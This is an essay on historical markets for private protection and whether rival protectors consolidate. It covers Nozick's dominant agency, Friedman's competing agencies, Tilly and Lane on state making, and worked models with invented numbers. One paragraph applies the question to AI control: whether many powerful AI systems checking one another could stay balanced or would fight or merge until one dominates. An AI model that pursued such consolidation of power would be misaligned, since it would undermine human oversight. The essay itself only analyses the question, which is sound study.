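# Historical markets for private protection and whether they consolidated

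## What a market for protection is

A market for protection exists where people obtain defence from private suppliers instead of a state. Such markets have appeared where a government had collapsed, was too weak or too far away to enforce the law, or had banned a trade, leaving the people in it without police or courts. The suppliers have included chieftains, former feudal guards, clan militias, religious courts and criminal gangs. Varese (2025), in *Production, Trade and Governance*, traces the modern study of the subject to essays the economic historian Frederic Lane published in 1958. Much of this work concerns whether the suppliers stay independent of one another or one of them ends up ruling the rest.

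Protection here means the defence of a person's property, safety or agreements by someone who can use or threaten force. A protector is anyone who supplies it, whether a chieftain, a mafia family, a militia, a court, a guild or a firm. Customers may give money, service or loyalty in return. The services Varese lists include settling disputes, guarding against thieves, recovering debts, keeping competitors away and enforcing price-fixing agreements between firms. Some of these services hurt people outside the deal. For example, a protector who scares off a builder's rival bidders harms both the rivals and whoever pays for the building.

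### Why protection is unlike most goods

*The Market for Protection and the Origin of the State* (Konrad and Skaperdas 2006) explains the demand for protection by starting with a world of peasants and bandits in which nobody sells it. Each peasant divides one unit of effort between farming and guarding. If he spends x on guarding, he produces 1 − x and keeps a share p(x) of it, so he ends up with p(x)(1 − x). People switch between farming and banditry until both yield the same income. In the simplest version, where p(x) = x, every peasant spends half his effort on guarding, half the population lives by robbery, and total output is a quarter of what it would be if nobody stole. A village watch or a wall gives each peasant more safety for the same effort than guarding alone, and a protector can sell peasants that advantage.

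Protection is hard to buy and sell because whoever can stop a robber can also rob. In *The political economy of organized crime*, Skaperdas (2001) asks how anyone can enforce a contract for protection when protection is what makes other contracts enforceable. A customer cheated by the town strongman needs a stronger one to enforce the deal, whereas a customer cheated by a baker can go to court or to the strongman.

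Protectors also compete differently from ordinary businesses. In Skaperdas's account, gangs arm themselves, defend the streets they hold and take more when a neighbour weakens, rather than cutting prices to win customers. More competition then means more effort spent on fighting and less on producing anything, contrary to the usual economic lesson that competition is beneficial. This conclusion depends heavily on customers lacking exit, meaning the ability to leave a protector for another one or for self-defence. Skaperdas points to a model by the economist Herschel Grossman in which customers freely choose whom to pay. In that model, protectors compete on price, and the effects on welfare can differ.

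Then there are the neighbours. A guard on one house may simply send the thief next door. Anderson and Bandiera (2001), in *From Wild West to the Godfather*, build this into a model in which the chance that an unguarded owner keeps his goods is 1/(1 + θT/U). T is the number of thieves who go after unguarded property, U is the number of unguarded owners, and θ measures how good the thieves are at finding what the owners hide. Take θ = 1, with 100 owners and 50 thieves. If nobody hires a guard, each owner keeps his goods two times in three. If 50 owners hire guards and all the thieves turn to the other 50, the chance for those 50 drops to one in two, and if 75 owners hire guards it drops to one in three for the rest. (These round numbers exaggerate the effect a little, because in the full model some thieves still try guarded property.)

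Bandiera (2002), in *Land Reform, the Market for Protection*, argues that each landowner does better by buying protection, whatever the others do, yet all of them can end up worse off than if none had bought it. This is a prisoners' dilemma. Guarding can also help neighbours, as in another of Grossman's models, which Bandiera discusses, where each person's guarding lowers thieves' success everywhere. Whether guarding harms or helps neighbours presumably depends on whether a thief who meets a guard moves on to the next farm or gives up thieving. If he moves on, a protector can have many willing customers who, as a group, would be better off without the protector's services.

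### Protection and extortion

Extortion is obtaining a payment by threatening to do the harm oneself. Consent does not distinguish it from an honest sale, because nearly everyone who pays a gangster agrees to pay. The United States legal definition, which Savona and Zanella quote, covers property that a person hands over "with his consent" when force or fear has induced that consent.

A better test is whether the protector controls the danger. In *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, the historical sociologist Tilly (1985) defines a racketeer as someone who produces a threat and then charges for removing it, while a legitimate protector shields people from a threat he has little control over. Tilly treats the difference as one of degree and applies the test to governments too. By this definition, a king who provokes a war and taxes his subjects for their defence against it is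 running a racket. The economist Mancur Olson's "stationary bandit", an armed ruler who stays in one place and taxes it regularly instead of looting it, falls somewhere on the same range from racketeer to legitimate protector.

A single payment can be both protection and extortion. In Lane's arithmetic, as Tilly reports it, a prince can hold off foreign enemies and keep order at home for 50 million pounds but collects 75 million in taxes. Lane called the extra 25 million tribute; two later economists who adapted his scheme called it extortion. Two thirds of every tax payment therefore buys protection, and people pay the other third because they dare not refuse the prince. The payer may still gain. A merchant who pays this prince 10 pounds for safe access to foreign markets, while his competitors pay their own princes 15, has a 5-pound advantage over them.

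The two can also mix in a way that no calculation can separate. In *Mafia*, the sociologist Gambetta (2000) retells the complaint of a Naples coachman who had just bought a useless horse in 1863. A member of the camorra, the Neapolitan counterpart of the mafia, used to check sales at the horse market and take a tip from both buyer and seller. He was now in jail, and the coachman, cheated in his absence, called him a great gentleman. The coachman seems to have valued the service, but a year earlier the same man had helped him pass off a blind horse as sound. Gambetta suggests that such a sale may remind everyone at the market what happens to buyers without a protector. A seller of protection therefore gains from some of the cheating that he is well placed to arrange.

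In 1876 the Tuscan landowner Leopoldo Franchetti published an account of his travels in Sicily. In a passage that Gambetta quotes, he called the distinction between avoiding harm and gaining a benefit largely artificial, because paying off a violent man both saves you from him and makes him your friend, with all the advantages of having such a friend.

Scholars disagree about whether protection or extortion comes first. Skaperdas, in earlier work with Constantinos Syropoulos, argued that people who are better at taking than at producing will rule by coercion. Anderson and Bandiera hold that mafias mainly sell defence against other predators, and that extortion is added once a coalition of protectors monopolises the market and can prey on the unprotected to raise demand. Counting protectors does not require settling this disagreement, because a payment belongs to a protection market if the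 payer gets some real defence in return, even if the protector imposed the deal.

### Four outcomes

Several protectors that share a region may stay separate, each with its own customers and armed men, at peace or at war with the others. They may form a cartel, staying separate but agreeing on territories, on who may enter the business, or on how members should behave. One of them may defeat, buy up or outgrow the rest until it is the only protector left. The philosopher Robert Nozick expected this outcome in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) and coined the name "dominant protective agency" for the protector that remains. A power from outside the region may instead take over all of them. Consolidation is a fall in the number of independent protectors in a region, in the extreme case to one.

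Sellers of protection can form a cartel without merging, though the two are easily confused. In Anderson and Bandiera's model, the mafia is a coalition that limits how many enforcers may operate but leaves each free to set his own prices. Gambetta's *Sicilian Mafia* (1993) treats the mafia as an industry that shares the Sicilian market with smaller groups. A cartel can also come close to having a single head. Skaperdas describes about ten groups in the Andean cocaine trade, some of which cooperated in the Medellín cartel. Its leader, Pablo Escobar, acted much like a ruler, settling disputes among the groups and levying "war taxes" on shippers.

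The border country between England and Scotland is a fair example of absorption from outside. The Percy and Dacre families kept their own castles and armies there, and the Tudor monarchs tolerated them for a time because they held off Scottish raiders. Tilly recounts that both families eventually submitted to the Crown. If we consider only the border country, an outside power absorbed the local protectors. It is equally correct to say that one protector got rid of some of its last rivals, if we consider the whole kingdom.

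### Ten villages

Even in the simplest case, whether a market for protection has consolidated depends on the area measured. Suppose a region has ten villages, each with a different protector whom nobody in that village can avoid. The market within each village is completely consolidated because villagers face a monopoly, but the regional market is not consolidated at all because each protector has only a tenth of the villages.

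| Arrangement | Protectors in the region | Protectors a villager can choose from at home |
|---|---|---|
| One protector in each village | 10 | 1 |
| The same ten, with an agreement on borders | 10 | 1 |
| One protector has taken over three neighbouring villages | 7 | 1 |
| Three protectors, each active in every village | 3 | 3 |
| One protector everywhere | 1 | 1 |

A region can consolidate from ten protectors to seven without leaving any villager with fewer protectors to choose from. A region with three protectors can also give its people more choice than a region with ten.

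In a local monopoly, one protector serves a village or district while other districts have different protectors. Skaperdas expects this pattern from gangs. Part of the reason is economies of scale, which means that the cost per customer falls as a protector grows. A man already guarding one house can watch the house next to it at little extra cost. This explains why a street has one protector, but the saving may not continue across a province, where the protector needs deputies, roads and some way of stopping the deputies from setting up on their own. Lane thought that the production of violence had large economies of scale. Even Nozick, who expected a single agency to prevail, allowed that there might be several agencies, each in its own territory.

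What a villager pays for protection depends largely on whether he can move to the next village. Skaperdas argues that a gang with no local competitor can charge more or less what it likes, especially if it does not expect to last or if residents cannot afford to move. For much of history, they could not. Konrad and Skaperdas cite serfs bound to the land and free peasants with few other places to go, whose position stayed the same when one ruler replaced another.

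### Four historical cases

From about 930 to the early 1260s, Icelandic farmers attached themselves to chieftains, who backed them in lawsuits and feuds. In return, the farmers supported the chieftains politically, accompanied them with weapons, and made some payments.

Mafia families have sold protection in Sicily since the nineteenth century, and Gambetta dates the first official report of a mafia there to 1838. Landowners who feared for their cattle and crops were early customers, and shopkeepers, politicians and drug traffickers have also paid.

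Somalia's central government fell in January 1991, and clan militias, businessmen's private guards and Islamic courts took over much of the work of keeping order. Traders, transport companies, aid agencies and households paid them to protect people and goods.

Between roughly the eleventh and sixteenth centuries, rulers of European trading centres offered foreign merchants safety for themselves and their goods in return for tolls and customs duties. Merchant guilds and leagues, including the German Hansa, bargained with those rulers and looked after their own members abroad.

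None of these cases is a clean experiment. Gambetta remarked in his book that the society of private protection that the libertarian economist Murray Rothbard wanted already exists in Sicily and is hardly a success. Mises Daily's *Should We Love or Loathe the Mafia?*, a review from an institute sympathetic to Rothbard, replies that Sicily has a government that outlaws private protection, and that outlawed trades attract violent people, as the alcohol trade did under Prohibition. The point about the government is fair, and it is a good reason to compare Sicily with Iceland and Somalia, where for long periods no central government could forbid anything.

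People who argue about how to control powerful AI cite such cases as evidence on whether many armed or powerful parties can keep order without a single authority above them. If independent protectors have kept the peace among themselves for generations, many powerful AI systems might do the same. If protectors tend to fight or merge until one is left, a plan that relies on many AI systems checking one another could fail in the same way.

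## The view that one protector comes to dominate

There are two main arguments that a protection market ends with one protector. In the first, customers move to the protector that already has the most customers, because quarrels among its own customers are cheaper to settle. In the second, the strongest protector defeats the rest, whatever customers want. Nozick's version of the first is the best known, though it also involves fighting. The second comes mainly from historians and economists who study how states began.

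### Nozick's argument

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick starts with people who have no government but mostly respect one another's rights. He borrows the setting from the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke, who held that everyone there may defend himself and punish those who wrong him. But people who judge their own cases exaggerate the harm and punish too harshly. The other side then retaliates, and neither side can be sure that the feud is over. Some victims are also too weak to punish anyone.

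People might respond by forming groups whose members all come when one of them calls. But then everybody is permanently on call, and one paranoid member can summon the whole group over nothing. Members also quarrel, and if the group stays out of it, the group may split into warring factions, and aggressors will join as many groups as they can to gain immunity. Nozick therefore expects the surviving groups to adopt some procedure for finding out who is right, and to hire guards. Entrepreneurs then start selling protection at various prices and refuse to defend clients who take revenge without permission.

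Suppose that a client of one agency accuses a client of another of theft. If both agencies reach the same verdict, there is little to fight about. If they disagree, one agency will try to punish a man whom the other has promised to defend. Nozick considers three possible outcomes:

- The agencies fight, and one of them always wins. The loser's clients are badly protected against the winner's clients, so they change to the winner.
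- Each agency wins the fights near its own base. People who live in one agency's area but pay the other either move house or change agencies.
- The agencies are evenly matched, or foresee that they will fight for ever. To avoid the expense, they agree to accept the decisions of a common court, or rules about which of them handles which cases.

Nozick concludes that in all three outcomes, almost everyone in an area ends up under one system for judging claims and enforcing rights, which is close to being a state. But only the first outcome leaves a single protector. The second produces local monopolies, and the third leaves the agencies in business with a court above them, which Nozick still calls one unified federal judicial system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* describes an objection to this step, made by Childs and Mack in the 1970s, that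 agencies sharing a court may still compete on price and on the kinds of protection they sell, perhaps too much for the arrangement to count as a state. I think the objection is right insofar as it treats the agencies as separate protectors.

Nozick also asks why protection should tend to monopoly when most goods do not. He answers that the value of protection depends on how strong other people's protectors are. The second-best car still gets its owner to work, but the second-strongest agency may be useless against a client of the strongest. As the strongest agency gains clients, a weaker one can protect its own clients against fewer people, so they leave and it declines further. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that an agency also becomes more valuable as it grows because disputes within one agency are presumably cheaper or easier to settle than disputes between agencies,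 which would be true even if no agency ever won a fight.

Nozick offers this as a possible history and does not claim that any actual state arose this way. He wants to answer anarchists who hold that every state must violate people's rights, so he needs to show only that a state could arise without violating them. He also thinks we learn something from seeing how a state could have arisen, even if real states arose differently. Historical cases therefore cannot refute his moral argument, but they can show whether the process he describes is strong enough to matter.

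Nozick also assumes that the agencies act in good faith. If one turned to plunder, the others might unite against it, or people might boycott its clients. He doubts that a boycott would do much, since people can hide which agency protects them and may prefer the wider protection that an aggressive agency offers. He expects an openly predatory agency to have a harder time than a state, because its victims would feel no duty to obey it.

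### How switching feeds on itself

One agency could come to dominate if disputes are cheaper to settle between clients of the same agency. Suppose that a dispute costs $50 more when the other party belongs to a different agency, and that people are equally likely to quarrel with anyone in the population. A client of an agency with 60% of the population has a 40% chance of facing an outsider, so he expects to pay an extra $20 per dispute. A client of an agency with 20% expects to pay an extra $40. If both agencies charge the same fees, a client of the smaller one saves an average of $20 per dispute by switching to the larger.

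Each client who leaves a small agency then widens the gap for those who stay. The table starts with one large agency and two small ones, and shows what happens as the small ones lose clients at an equal rate.

| Share of the large agency | Share of each small agency | Extra cost per dispute, large | Extra cost per dispute, small | Saving from moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | $20 | $40 | $20 |
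| 70% | 15% | $15 | $42.50 | $27.50 |
| 80% | 10% | $10 | $45 | $35 |
| 90% | 5% | $5 | $47.50 | $42.50 |

Two agencies that each serve half the population offer the same deal. But if one gains more clients by chance, others have a reason to join it, even if size is its only advantage.

This pull is stronger for people who have disputes more often. Someone who has one dispute every ten years saves only $2 a year by leaving the 20% agency for the 60% one, and the small agency could keep him with a slightly lower fee or a guard who arrives faster. Someone who has a dispute every month, as a trader might, would save $240 a year.

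A common court also weakens the pull. If it cuts the extra cost of a dispute between agencies from $50 to $5, the first saving in the table falls from $20 to $2. Nozick's third outcome therefore makes his first less likely, because small agencies can survive more easily when they can settle disputes with large ones cheaply.

Whether one agency comes to dominate also depends on who quarrels with whom. Suppose there are ten villages of equal size, nine out of ten disputes are between people of the same village, and a dispute between customers of different agencies costs each of them $50 extra. One village has its own agency, and another agency serves the other nine. A villager who stays with the village agency expects to pay an average of $5 extra per dispute. If he alone switches to the larger agency, he expects to pay $45 extra, because most of his disputes are with neighbours who are still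 with the old one. The incentive to avoid these extra costs therefore leads to one dominant agency when everyone deals with everyone, but to stable local monopolies when people deal mostly with their neighbours.

The economist Tyler Cowen argued in 1992 that the cooperation needed for shared courts also makes collusion possible. For a common court to work, the agencies must be able to punish a member that ignores the court's rulings, for example by refusing to deal with it. They can use the same punishment against a member that cuts its prices, or shut out a newcomer. In the example above, a newcomer's first client would pay $50 extra for every dispute, compared with at most $5 for clients of agencies that share the court. The established agencies could then raise their prices by up to $45 per expected dispute before the newcomer became attractive. The result would be a cartel with much of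 the power of a single protector. Whether agencies would actually collude presumably depends on how many there are and how easily each can see what the others charge. Cowen also assumes that the agencies act as a group, and the economist David Friedman replied that separate agreements between pairs of agencies would be enough to settle disputes.

### The argument from force

Unlike Nozick's argument, the argument from force does not need to assume that customers can leave a weak protector. Frederic Lane thought that protection tended toward monopoly because rival protectors raise one another's costs. A lord with a new competitor has to hire more soldiers, and his subjects pay for them, so one protector can defend a territory for less than two can.

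The size of that territory depends on the technology of war and transport. Lane (1958), in *Economic Consequences of Organized Violence*, used the idea of a natural monopoly, a market that one supplier can serve more cheaply than several. He thought that in much of medieval Europe, a government that ruled more than one province was too large to be efficient. By the seventeenth century, a government could hardly hold even one province unless its army was strong enough to conquer a national kingdom. He suggested that in the age of atomic weapons there was perhaps no natural monopoly smaller than the whole world. On this view, many protectors can coexist for centuries, until better weapons or transport make larger ones viable and a costly period of competition follows.

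Such periods are hard to match to particular inventions. The economic historian Richard Bean credited fifteenth-century cannon with the growth of large European states. Tilly objects that artillery sieges of fortified cities became common only in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, and that builders soon responded to cannon with new kinds of fortification. He also points out that the Habsburg Empire broke up, while Poland and Russia lasted as large but loosely knit states.

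Lane's monopolists did not fully control their customers. He mentions serfs who ran away to towns, where they could hide for a year and a day, and smugglers in border regions. A king could set a higher salt tax in the middle of his kingdom than near its frontiers, because people near the frontiers could buy smuggled salt.

Tilly describes how a successful protector gets rid of the others. A lord who wants to make war needs men, food and money, which he takes from the people he controls. To collect them, he builds up tax offices, courts and police, which he also uses against local rivals. With the rivals gone, he can collect more and fight larger wars. Tilly calls the removal of rivals inside a territory "state making" and puts it on the same continuum as gang warfare. He thinks national states were an unplanned by-product of rulers' efforts to beat their competitors.

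Tilly's examples show that the process was slow. The Tudors broke up the great lords' private armed bands, razed their fortresses and discouraged them from settling disputes by violence. In France, Louis XIII and his minister Richelieu began destroying the castles of rebel lords in the 1620s, yet great nobles were still raising armies in the Fronde, the mid-century civil wars. Before the French Revolution, every European government also ruled through local magnates, who were potential rivals with some access to force. Tilly also finds that fewer states generally came out of each large war than had gone into it.

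Tilly's account is plausible for Western Europe, where protectors did consolidate, but it does not establish how often protectors elsewhere fought for centuries without a winner. Tilly himself says that his essay contains "no evidence worthy of the name".

### Why a winner might restrain himself

Mancur Olson argued that self-interest can restrain an armed ruler who has a territory to himself, even without a contract between ruler and ruled. Boix (2014), in *State Building in Historical Perspective*, lists Olson among the theorists who put violence at the centre of the origin of the state, after earlier theorists had explained it as such a contract. Boix notes that one weakness of the contract theory is that a ruler has little reason to keep his side of the bargain once he alone controls force.

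Suppose a village can harvest 100 sacks of grain (the numbers here are invented). Roving bandits take everything they find, since whatever they leave will go to the next band. The next year the villagers grow only the 20 sacks they can hide. A stationary bandit who drives the others off and takes 40% every year might leave the villagers enough reason to grow 90 sacks, of which he gets 36 and they keep 54. After three years he has collected 108 sacks, more than the 100 the rovers took in their one raid. He also has a reason to invest in the village. If he uses 6 sacks a year to maintain a watchtower that raises the harvest from 90 to 110, his share rises by 8 sacks, a net gain of 2.

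The example explains why villagers might prefer one bandit to many, but not why there should be only one in the region, since ten villages could each have a stationary bandit. The bandit's restraint also depends on his expecting to stay. If he thinks a rival will throw him out next spring, he does best by taking all 90 sacks now.

### A model in which the rivalry lasts

Konrad and Skaperdas reach a different result when they add armed protectors to their model of peasants and bandits. In the simplest version without protectors, each peasant ends up with a quarter of what he could produce in perfect safety. They then add a single ruler from outside, who hires guards to keep bandits away and an elite corps to collect tribute and watch the guards. The guards protect the farms more efficiently than the peasants could, but the ruler takes whatever the peasants cannot keep from him.

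If peasants can resist the ruler as well as they could resist bandits, each still ends up with a quarter, and the ruler keeps the whole gain. If they can't resist him as well, they are worse off than without him. In one of Konrad and Skaperdas's examples, the peasant keeps 4/27, or about 15%. Total output can then also fall below its level in anarchy, if the elite corps is more than a sixth of the population. Konrad and Skaperdas present this as contrary to some of what Olson and the economist Martin McGuire argued about the benefits of a single ruler.

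A profitable ruler attracts imitators, so in the next version of the model, anyone may become a lord. Each lord has to hire warriors to keep the others from taking his peasants. In the simplest case, a lord's share of the peasants equals his share of all the warriors.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the number of peasants is fixed and that protection yields 144 sacks of grain a year after the peasants have kept what they can and the guards have taken their pay. A lord without rivals needs no warriors. Rival lords each hire warriors until another sack spent on them would bring in less than a sack.

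| Lords | Each spends on warriors | Each receives | Each has left | Total spent on warriors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 144 | 144 | 0 |
| 2 | 36 | 72 | 36 | 72 |
| 3 | 32 | 48 | 16 | 96 |
| 4 | 27 | 36 | 9 | 108 |

If what a lord spends on staff plus what he could have earned as a farmer is 12 sacks, a third lord will enter but a fourth will not. The region settles at three lords, who together spend two thirds of the gains from protection fighting one another.

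Konrad and Skaperdas therefore predict that the most likely stable outcome is lasting, wasteful rivalry rather than one dominant protector. In the main version of their model, peasants get the same under competing protectors, a single protector or none, and the rivalry uses up the surplus that a single ruler would have kept. Pavlov and Sardell (2021), in *Economic Origins of the Sicilian Mafia*, summarise the result differently, as leaving peasants worse off under competing protectors than under one or none. Peasants do better only if they govern themselves, and Konrad and Skaperdas found no case in which self-governing villages survive next to armed lords. In their worked example with two lords, staying independent takes half of every villager's effort.

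The prediction of lasting rivalry depends on an assumption about fighting. In this model, doubling a lord's warriors at most doubles his weight in the contest, and a smaller lord keeps his proportionate share of the peasants instead of losing everything. If an army twice as large were four times as effective, as Lane's economies of scale might imply, larger lords could drive out smaller ones. Which assumption is right presumably varies with terrain and weapons. Konrad and Skaperdas's is closer for a mountain valley with one narrow entrance, and Lane's is closer for an open plain with good roads.

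The model also leaves out deals between the lords. The three lords in the table could save 96 sacks a year by disarming together or merging. In *On the Economics of Organized Crime*, Kumar and Skaperdas (2008) agree that gangs could in principle save resources by cooperating or consolidating, but they expect such arrangements to be unstable because these often depend on one leader and break down when he disappears. They also acknowledge that a gang with too few fighters may lose everything to a neighbour.

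Other models produce cycles. In a 1989 model by the economist Dan Usher, which Pavlov and Sardell review, a society alternates between anarchy and despotism. A historian who looked at a single decade of such a society could find either one protector or none, and would be wrong to treat either as the final state.

### What to expect in the historical cases

These arguments lead to different expectations about Iceland, Sicily, Somalia and the merchant guilds.

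| Case | If customers' choices decide | If larger forces are much stronger | If costly rivalry lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iceland | Farmers leave small chieftains for the one with the most followers | One chieftain conquers the others | Several chieftains remain and spend more and more on fighting |
| Sicily | Customers drift towards the largest mafia family | One family takes over the others' territories | Families keep their territories and arm against each other |
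| Somalia | Traders and households move to whoever already protects the most people | One militia or court defeats the rest | Militias keep fighting over the same towns and roads |
| Merchant guilds | Merchants gather under the protector that most of their trading partners use | A few strong rulers absorb the smaller ones and dictate terms to merchants | Many rulers remain, and their wars eat up the tolls |

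The final number of protectors will often not distinguish the first two columns, so the order of events matters. If customers left the smaller protectors before those protectors had lost any fights, that supports the argument from cheaper disputes. If they left only after a defeat, the evidence fits both Nozick's first outcome and Lane and Tilly's account. The order is especially important in the case of the Islamic Courts Union, which took control of Mogadishu in 2006. If customers had no real choice of protector, as may have been true in much of Sicily, their preferences cannot explain the result.

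If Cowen is right, we should find a stable number of protectors who keep newcomers out and punish members for breaking the rules. Sicily is the obvious place to look for this. Olson's argument is more about prices than the number of protectors. Protectors who feel secure should take moderate, regular payments, while those who expect to lose their territory should take all they can. We can use the guilds to test Konrad and Skaperdas's pessimism about self-government. A guild that had to match a king's army would be in the same position as the independent villages they describe, except that merchants, unlike peasants, could take their business to another port.

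## The view that protection can stay divided

The best-known argument that many protectors can share a region indefinitely comes from Friedman (1973). *The Machinery of Freedom* describes a society without a government, where private agencies sell protection and private courts sell judgments. Like Nozick, Friedman starts with a client of one agency accusing a client of another. He thinks such disputes would rarely lead to a fight between the agencies, because fights are expensive and the agencies are businesses.

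In his example, a man comes home to find his television gone. His agency, Tannahelp, has a camera in the living room, which shows a man named Joe Bock carrying the set out. Tannahelp tells Bock that six large employees will collect it in the morning, and Bock replies that his own agency, Dawn Defense, will protect him. If Dawn sends eight men, there will be a fight. Whoever wins, both agencies may have to pay their staff more for the danger and raise their fees, and a third agency will take their customers. The two agencies therefore hire an arbitrator. If the arbitrator clears Bock, Tannahelp compensates Bock and Dawn for their trouble. If the arbitrator finds Bock guilty, Dawn stands aside while Tannahelp takes the set.

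Friedman calls this arrangement makeshift. Established agencies would choose the court by contract before any dispute arose, since a murderer who could choose afterwards would want a lenient judge. Each pair of agencies could use a different court with different laws, and one agency could pay the other to settle a disagreement about the law. Suppose the death penalty is worth $20,000 a year to one agency's customers, and avoiding it is worth $40,000 a year to another's. The second agency can pay the first $30,000 a year to accept a court that never imposes it, which can leave both sets of customers better off without the agencies having to merge.

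On this view, agencies would stay peaceful because their customers could leave. Friedman asks us to imagine that everyone in the world lives in a trailer and speaks the same language. If the president of France announced conscription and a war tax, everyone would leave the country by the next morning. Changing agencies would be even easier, because nobody would have to move. An agency run by thieves for thieves would fail because stolen goods are usually worth more to their owner than to the thief. Victims would therefore pay more to defeat the agency than thieves would pay to keep it going.

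### What a cheap court does to a large agency

In the earlier example, a dispute cost $50 more when the other party belonged to a different agency. A client who moves to a larger agency saves, on average per dispute, that extra cost multiplied by the difference between the two agencies' shares of the population. If the extra cost falls, the saving falls in proportion.

| Extra cost of a dispute between agencies | Saving from moving from a 20% agency to a 60% one | Saving from moving from a 5% agency to a 90% one |
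|---|---|---|
| $50 | $20 | $42.50 |
| $5 | $2 | $4.25 |
| $1 | $0.40 | $0.85 |
| $0 | $0 | $0 |

If a court cuts the extra cost to $1, an agency that has shrunk to 5% of the population can keep a client who has one dispute a year by charging him 85 cents less than the giant. If the extra cost falls to zero, size gives no advantage in disputes.

Friedman and Nozick both expect evenly matched agencies to agree on a court. Nozick thinks the agreement makes them parts of one system, while Friedman thinks it lets them remain separate, because a client who can get a judgment against anyone has little reason to care whether his agency would win a battle.

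Friedman (1996), in *Anarchy and Efficient Law*, offers some evidence that agencies would settle disputes rather than fight. Insurance companies, like protection agencies, deal with each other repeatedly, and they can either settle a claim or fight it expensively in court. In the studies he cites, fewer than 10% of medical malpractice claims went to trial, and only about 1% of injury claims from car accidents were tried to a verdict. But if an insurer refuses to settle, a court can make it pay, however large it is. Two protection agencies that fail to agree can only resort to force, so a small one may have to settle on much worse terms.

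### How many agencies there is room for

Friedman thinks a more serious danger is that the agencies will join together and rule. He thinks a conspiracy might be practical if two or three of them covered the whole United States. If there were 10,000, the customers of any group that began to act like a government would hire someone else to protect them from it. He guesses that the number would be nearer 10,000 than 3 because, judging by today's police forces, an agency protecting a million people is already far too large to be efficient. In a population of 250 million, 10,000 agencies would average 25,000 clients each, and even if each agency had a million clients, there would be 250 of them.

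The weak point is the comparison with police forces, which catch thieves but do not have to defeat rival police forces. In a 2005 discussion on Econlib, Friedman himself wrote that economies of scale probably extend to larger sizes in violent conflict than in enforcing people's rights. The number of agencies that survive would then depend on whether they mainly fight or mainly enforce rights. This is close to Lane's view that the technology of war determines how large a protector has to be. It also makes the argument partly circular, because small agencies are viable as long as courts settle disputes, and courts are safe as long as no agency is large. A region that starts with many small agencies might keep them, while one that starts with a few large agencies might never develop many small ones.

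The economist Bryan Caplan had opened that discussion with a student's question about why states have lasted for thousands of years if protection has such weak economies of scale. Caplan answered that early markets were so small that each place had room for only one protector, which became a government and has shut out competitors ever since. One reader objected that if the case for monopoly had been weakening for so long, there should be more exceptions than medieval Iceland, and more recent ones. This is a good objection, but a government strong enough to jail competitors could suppress exceptions for a long time.

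*Rejoinder to David Friedman on the Economics of Anarchy* (Cowen 1994) disputes Friedman's way of counting protection agencies, pointing out that America has many police forces and local governments, and they still collude. Cowen would instead count the independent bodies that can give a final ruling. If 10,000 agencies answer to one court that can turn the rest against any of them, the court is the real protector, though there may be no such court if each pair of agencies has its own agreement. Cowen expects that many small agencies would at best produce many small governments, like the Swiss cantons, and that these governments would consolidate over time.

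### The anarchist replies to Nozick

Other anarchists attacked Nozick's steps one by one. An Independent Institute collection of the debate includes essays by Murray Rothbard and Roy Childs. Rothbard titled his essay "Robert Nozick and the Immaculate Conception of the State" because he thought that real states began in conquest and none had arisen innocently, as Nozick describes. Nozick claimed only that a state could arise innocently, so this objection does not refute him, but it does mean Nozick's argument justifies no existing government.

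Rothbard also doubted that agencies would fight over honest disagreements, because customers want protection that is "efficient and quiet" (quoted by Econlib) and every agency would know it. If two courts disagreed, he suggested, the parties could go to an appeal judge, and the verdict of any two courts would be final, so no single court would need to stand above all the others. He expected agencies to band together against any that turned outlaw.

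Childs disputed the step by which Nozick's dominant agency becomes a state. In Nozick's account, the agency forbids outsiders to punish its clients by methods it considers unreliable. This leaves the outsiders less able to defend themselves, so the agency owes them compensation, which it may pay by protecting them cheaply. Childs imagined a new agency that copies the approved methods exactly. The dominant agency would have no grounds for stopping it. Because the new agency owes no compensation, it could charge less and attract clients until the state was again one agency among several.

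The reply works against a dominant agency that obeys Nozick's moral rules. An agency that ignores those rules can invent a reason to ban the newcomer. The newcomer also needs a cheap way to settle disputes with the dominant agency's clients, or the extra cost could easily exceed what it saves by not paying compensation.

### Common standards and fixed prices

Cowen argued that agencies able to punish an outlaw could also punish a member that cut its prices. Caplan and Stringham (2003), in *Networks, Law, and the Paradox of Cooperation*, reply that he fails to separate self-enforcing agreements from those that are not. Firms don't have to be ordered to avoid one that cheats or shoots people, but a firm that boycotts a price-cutter gives up profitable business for the benefit of its competitors. Caplan had drawn a similar distinction in an earlier paper, *Outline of a Critique of Tyler Cowen's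 "Law as a Public Good"* (1993).

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten agencies have 1,000 clients each, that every client has one dispute a year, and that serving a client costs $100. The agencies share a court, which cuts the extra cost of a dispute between them from $50 to $5, and they agree to charge $150. Each makes $50,000 a year. An agency that secretly cuts its price to $140 and doubles its clients makes $80,000, so each is tempted to cheat. But if an agency left the court, nine tenths of its clients' disputes would cost $45 more. That averages $40.50 per client a year, and the agency would have to lower its price by about that much to keep its clients.

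Cowen's cartel could respond by expelling the price-cutter from the court. The price-cutter now has 20% of all clients, and their disputes with the other 80% would cost them an extra $36 a year on average, far more than the $10 they save on the fee. But the other agencies' clients would also pay an average of $9 a year more, because one in five of their disputes is with a client of the expelled agency. Any member could spare its clients that $9 by making a private deal with the price-cutter, and if members do so, the punishment fails.

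Cowen and Sutter (2005), in *Conflict, Cooperation and Competition in Anarchy*, accept that fixing prices takes more organisation than running a court, but argue that the agencies could still shut out newcomers. A shared court already needs procedures for admitting members, expelling them and choosing judges. The members could vote never to arbitrate with a new agency, and threaten to expel any member that did. They could also agree not to hire any arbitrator who worked for the newcomer, and a breach of that agreement would be easier to detect than a secret discount.

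With the same numbers, boycotting a newcomer that has 1% of all clients costs the other agencies' clients an average of 45 cents a year, while the newcomer's own clients pay almost $45. A cartel can therefore exclude a small newcomer cheaply, even if it can't afford to expel a large member. Caplan and Stringham's reply is stronger on prices than on entry, and Friedman's argument needs free entry so that unhappy customers have another agency to switch to.

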